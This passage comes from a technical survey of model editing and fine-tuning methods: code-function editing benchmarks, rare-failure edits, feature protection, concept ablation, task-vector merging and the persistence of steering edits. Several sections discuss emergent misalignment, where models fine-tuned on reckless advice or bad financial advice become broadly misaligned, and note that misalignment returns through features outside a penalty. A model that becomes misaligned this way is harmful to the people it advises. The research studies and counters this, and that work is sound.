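A program can also pass the tests by avoiding the changed function. In one problem, `math.sqrt()` had been changed to return its result inside a tuple. After a PMET edit, CodeQwen wrote a program that checked every integer up to n instead of using a square root, which is slower but gives the right answer.

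To count such workarounds, Chhetri and colleagues selected problems where the original model had used the function in question. With GRACE, CodeLlama solved 41% of these problems but used the new form in only 13%. No combination of method and model used the new form correctly in more than 19% of the problems.

They also wrote ten problems that can't be solved without the target function. Pass@5 was between 0.40 and 0.80 before editing and never above 0.20, or two problems out of ten, afterwards. Even a score of 0.20 may not show any learning, because two of the ten problems concern a change that only adds an optional argument, so the old call still works.

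These results are much worse than those of Gu and colleagues, partly because correcting the next token in a short prompt is easier than getting a model to use a changed function throughout a new program.

### Many edits in one model

Each new edit is a small training run that doesn't include the earlier edits, so a model can lose them as it loses other features missing from its training data. When Chhetri and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model, MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET and ROME reduced Pass@5 to 0.00 on both sets in all three models. After the PMET edits, CodeQwen produced strings such as "defdefdef", which can compile because Python parses them as a name.

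FT-L kept a Pass@5 of 0.26 to 0.42 on the generalization set and 0.33 to 0.40 on the specificity set. GRACE did best, with 0.52 to 0.58 on generalization and 0.81 to 0.95 on specificity. Its separate entries don't overwrite each other. A-GRACE did about as well as GRACE in CodeQwen but collapsed in the other two models. A-GRACE's encoder may have matched too many prompts to stored corrections, a problem that grows with the number of entries.

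### Rare failures and rare side effects

Kolpona builds edits only for frequent kinds of failure. Farazi and colleagues show why a rare one offers little to gain. If an edit changes the output in a fraction P of tasks, the gain in accuracy is

P × (r − s),

where r is the share of those tasks that go from failure to success and s is the share that go the other way. If the trigger opens in 1% of tasks, even a perfect edit adds at most one percentage point.

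A rare failure is also hard to test. Suppose an edit turns a failure into a success whenever it is triggered. The test needs at least five such tasks, and none where a success becomes a failure, for the probability of getting that result by chance to fall below 5% (1/2⁵ is about 3%). Finding five takes about 500 practice tasks if the failure occurs in 1% of them, and 5,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. Farazi and colleagues screened single edits on 128 to 512 tasks. Very rare failures may also provide too few examples to compute the trigger.

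Some mistakes have no linear trigger that separates them from ordinary text, however often they occur, and the method skips these. Errors in the logic of a design mostly remained. According to Farazi and colleagues, every edit they kept removed an obstacle that the model already detected internally.

The paired test, like an average loss, can also miss damage to rare features. A trigger, like a probe, may behave unexpectedly on inputs missing from its data. Farazi and colleagues checked several hundred thousand ordinary positions for false activations, but this check covers only the features that occur in those positions.

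In the smaller model, the researchers replaced neurons that had low average activation on the practice tasks. Some of those neurons may have served features that are rare in Verilog but useful elsewhere. In the 27-billion-weight model, they avoided this risk by adding empty neurons and writing only into those.

Python problems are a partial check on the edits, since no Python task was used to build them. The edited 4-billion-weight model improved from 84.8% to 91.5% on one set of Python problems and from 67.7% to 77.5% on another, and stayed about the same on a third. The edits did not visibly harm common Python skills, and apparently removed habits that also cause failures in Python.

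Chhetri and colleagues' benchmark could test this more directly. They placed every problem with a rare function in the specificity set and filled the rest of that set with problems about the most frequent functions. But they report only one score for the whole set, so it isn't known whether edits damage rare functions more than common ones.

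## Protecting or blocking a feature during fine-tuning

A developer who already knows which features matter can protect useful ones during fine-tuning, or keep the model from relying on an unwanted one, instead of editing the finished model. Protection has worked well in tests so far, but a blocked feature can come back in another form.

### Training the output layer faster

Developers often give the hidden layers a lower learning rate than the output layer, to limit changes to pretrained features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* analyses how a network can still learn a new feature this way. The network computes

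f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + …,

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each vector w is a feature, and a is its weight in the output layer. Pretraining has already found all the features that the new task needs except one. A spare neuron is available for the missing feature, with a very short w that points in a random direction.

In the theory, the output weights adjust fast enough to always be optimal for the current features. The length of each vector w then stays constant, and for a given gradient its direction turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖². If the old vectors have length 1 and the spare one has length 0.01, the spare vector needs an output weight about 100 times as large to have the same effect, which makes its gradient 100 times as large. A step of a given size also turns it 100 times as far, so it turns 10,000 times as fast. The new feature can therefore form before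 the old ones have moved noticeably.

The main experiment used 20 old features, one new feature and 4,000 training examples with 500 dimensions each. With a learning rate of 0.01 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the hidden layer, the network learned the new feature with almost no distortion of the old ones. Pulling the hidden weights toward their pretrained values worked about as well, but both methods needed many more passes through the data than the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning distorted the old features, and training the output layer first only delayed the distortion. When the output layer was trained first, test error was lowest after 160 passes, before the network had properly learned the new feature. By pass 5,000 the network had partly learned it, but test error had risen because the old features had moved. A cosine similarity of about 0.997 between an old feature's vectors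 before and after fine-tuning was low enough to harm predictions.

A further experiment used a network that had actually been pretrained and a new task that needed only 10 of the 20 old features. The faster output layer again caused little distortion across all 20. The other 10 features no longer affected the correct answer, but they appeared as often as before because the inputs still varied along all 20 directions. The experiment therefore shows that the method protects features the task doesn't need, but not that it protects features missing from the data.

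Mai and colleagues found that freezing the output layer of an image classifier made its features worse, which is consistent with the benefit of training the output layer faster.

### Keeping the activations close to their old values

A pull toward the old weights can restrict harmless changes. For example, doubling the weights into a neuron that uses σ and halving the weights out of it changes nothing in the network's output, but moves the weights a long way. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore penalise changes in the activations instead. Their method, LDIFS, adds this term to the training loss:

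λ × (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖².

Here Φ(xᵢ) is a list of activations from several layers for image xᵢ, Φ₀(xᵢ) is the same list from the pretrained network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Using only the last layer's activations was not effective.

They fine-tuned CLIP on each of ten image datasets. To measure forgetting, they refitted a linear probe for each of several other datasets and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on the pretrained network. The table gives averages of their ten results. The last three methods train the output layer first.

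| Method | Accuracy on the new dataset (%) | Change on other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| Output layer first | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| With a pull toward the old weights | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| With a penalty on changed activations | 91.7 | +0.9 |

The penalty on activations gave the best result on other datasets in eight of the ten cases. Because the probes were new, the drop under ordinary fine-tuning means some information had become harder to extract. The drop was largest after training on photographs of house numbers, where the penalty reduced it from 11.1 points to 0.3.

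Surprisingly, this protects features of other datasets even though the penalty uses only the fine-tuning images. The linear network of Kumar and colleagues partly explains why. Its first layer changes only along input directions that occur in the data, so if its activations for those inputs stay the same, the whole layer does. This isn't guaranteed in deeper networks, where a rare feature that depends on an unusual combination of inputs could still change.

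### Removing a direction from the activations

Blocking a feature has the opposite aim. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one approach in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. During training, it removes a chosen direction d, of length 1, from the activations h:

h′ = h − d(d·h).

If d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then d·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d. To remove several mutually perpendicular directions, one subtracts a term for each.

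The projection also removes the gradient's component along d. If g is the gradient with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to h is g − d(d·g), so the layers below get no signal to strengthen the feature. Weights that read h′ get no input along d, so gradient descent leaves their response to that direction unchanged, as it would if the feature never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used this kind of projection against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The models in this experiment learned to give reckless advice, whereas the best-known case involves insecure code.

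To find the directions, Nadaf ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was the same, the differences in activations reflect the description. Nadaf did this for four subjects before any fine-tuning and found that the main directions overlapped strongly.

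After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced that share to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the directions after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

With the feature blocked, the model no longer did the intended task. Its tendency to give reckless advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recklessness was probably part of what the model had to learn, so it could not do the task without the blocked feature. The scores for the task and for misalignment also come from the same rating of answers, so any change that makes all answers more responsible lowers both. The experiment therefore can't show how much the projection would harm a task that doesn't need the feature.

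Blocking weight updates instead of activations had no effect. When Nadaf removed the part of each gradient that would change what the weights write along these directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. The pretrained weights could already write along these directions, so activity there could probably still rise when their inputs changed.

A projection can also restrict which inputs an update responds to. Models that answer questions about videos can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces VETO, which collects activations for questions without videos and finds their main directions. After each training step, it removes the part of the LoRA update that responds to those directions, so the layer's response to them stays as it was before fine-tuning. This prevents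 new reliance on the shortcut but does not remove any that the model already had.

### Limiting a feature without removing it

A penalty can keep a feature from growing stronger while leaving it available to the task. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) applies such a penalty to 20 entries of a sparse autoencoder. To choose the entries, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They looked for entries whose directions could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the copy.

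During fine-tuning, they run the original model on the same text. If misalignment goes with higher activity in entry k, the penalty for that entry is

max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²,

where z_k is its current activation and z_k⁰ its activation in the original model. If z_k⁰ is 2, an activation of 3 adds 1 to the penalty, and an activation of 1 adds nothing. For entries that become less active with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

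At one setting, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. Performance on the intended task, which was again to produce bad advice or insecure code, fell by 4.14%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The same 20 entries worked for all six kinds of data, although the researchers had chosen them using financial advice alone.

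This is a much better trade-off than the complete loss of the task in Nadaf's experiment. One likely reason is that the penalty keeps each feature at its original strength instead of removing it. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much this difference mattered.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze every layer above the penalized one, so it could return without changes to those layers. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, which suggests that other features in that layer now carried the signal. A new search found such features, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

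### Where a blocked feature goes

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed one blocked feature through training. They made 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared in front of land and every waterbird in front of water, so the image network DINOv2 could learn the labels from either the bird or the background. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was only 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background.

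To find the background direction v, they placed each of 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the differences in activations. They then penalised the square of v·∇s, where ∇s is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. This product measures how fast the score changes as the activations move along v. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the background to classify, but does not directly penalise information about the background in the activations.

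This penalty and several variants raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. The basic version suppressed the feature, as intended, but a probe fitted before training still detected the background almost perfectly.

When v stayed fixed during training, the network began to represent the background along another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing v often enough counteracted this. When v was recomputed every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%.

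Penalising the square of (v·∇s)(v·z), where z is the activation, could remove the feature, because training can make this product small by shrinking v·z. The network can then stop representing the background as well as stop using it. When this happened, the activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, and even a newly fitted nonlinear probe could not tell them apart, which looks like overwriting.

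The background could also survive in a form that no linear probe can detect. Fel and colleagues tested LEACE, which removes a feature by making the average activation the same for examples with and without it. The table shows how information can remain after this kind of removal.

| Background | Possible activations | Average | Product of the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
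| Water | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The product of the coordinates separates land from water here, although no straight line does. Similarly, in DINOv2, at the layer where LEACE was applied, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, close to guessing, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A failed linear probe at one layer is therefore not enough to show that a network has lost a feature, even if the probe is newly fitted.

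### Adding rare words with weight arithmetic

A developer can also use fine-tuning to add a feature that was rare in pretraining, then keep only part of the resulting weight change. Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector*, did this with Whisper, a speech model that transcribes and translates. They chose ten names that Whisper got wrong, such as Carcassonne and Voltaire. For each name, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on more than 1,100 synthetic examples of Chinese speech with English translations.

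The task vector for name i is the change in the weights, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original model and θᵢ the fine-tuned copy. A merged model has the weights

θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …,

where the coefficients α set how much of each change to add. One variant, TIES, first discards the smaller half of the changes in each vector. If it combines several vectors, it also drops changes whose sign disagrees with the overall direction for that weight. The "without fine-tuning" in the title applies only to the merging, since each vector still requires a training run.

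The table compares models for a single name, with results averaged over the ten names. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better.

| Model | BLEU, sentences with the name | BLEU, other sentences | Character errors in Chinese transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 35.7 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 67.9 | 37.6 | – |
| Halfway between the two | 67.0 | 40.6 | 18.8 |
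| TIES | 65.5 | 40.8 | 9.7 |

Jing and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models' Chinese transcription collapsed entirely, but give no error rate. Every fine-tuning example contained Chinese speech, but none involved transcribing it. The models must still have understood the speech, because they translated it better than before. Fine-tuning therefore probably suppressed their ability to transcribe, perhaps because they had learned to answer Chinese speech only in English.

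TIES kept most of the gain in translation and, on average, the original accuracy in transcription. But transcription improved for six names and got worse for four, and the error rate for the Berlin Wall rose from 10.1% to 21.8%.

Merging also became less effective as the number of names grew. Jing and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the vectors. The vectors' coefficients are equal and sum to one, so merging ten names also shrinks each vector to a tenth of its original size.

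### Whether an edit survives later training

A developer may edit a model and release it, and a user may then fine-tune it on data unrelated to the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what happens to an edit that makes answers shorter. They found a direction d for brevity by comparing activations on prompts that asked for brief answers with activations on prompts that led to long ones. They then strengthened this direction in the weight matrices W that write to the model's main stream of activations:

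W′ = W + a × d(dᵀW),

where a sets the strength of the edit. If a is 0.5, whatever these weights add along d becomes one and a half times as large.

They edited five models and trained them further in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on general instructions with written answers, and reinforcement learning with a separate model to score the answers. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to prompts that asked for a very brief summary.

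| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The edit's effect survived reinforcement learning in all five models. Models that had the same training without the edit averaged 95.9 tokens, so the training's preference for short answers can't be the only reason. Supervised fine-tuning left the effect intact in the three Llama models but removed most of it in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. Supervised fine-tuning had no matching control, so it may have shortened the Llama models' answers by itself.

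Further training left the edit in the weights even where the behaviour it had produced disappeared, so checking the weights doesn't show whether an edit still works. Glass and colleagues measured the length of dᵀW before the edit, after it and after further training. For example, if the edit raises this length from 1 to 1.5 and training lowers it to 1.49, training has undone 2% of the edit. For the brevity edit, training never undid more than 0.1%. SOLAR therefore returned to long answers through changes elsewhere in the network, much as misalignment returned through features outside the penalty in *BLOCK-EM*.

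Glass and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, that an edited behaviour persists when the later data don't contradict it and weakens when they do. The brevity results mostly fit this, since few of the training examples directly opposed short answers. But all five models had the same supervised data, so the data alone can't explain why the edit lasted in Llama and failed in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues also didn't vary the share of examples that contradict an edit, so it isn't known how rare such examples must be for the edit to last.
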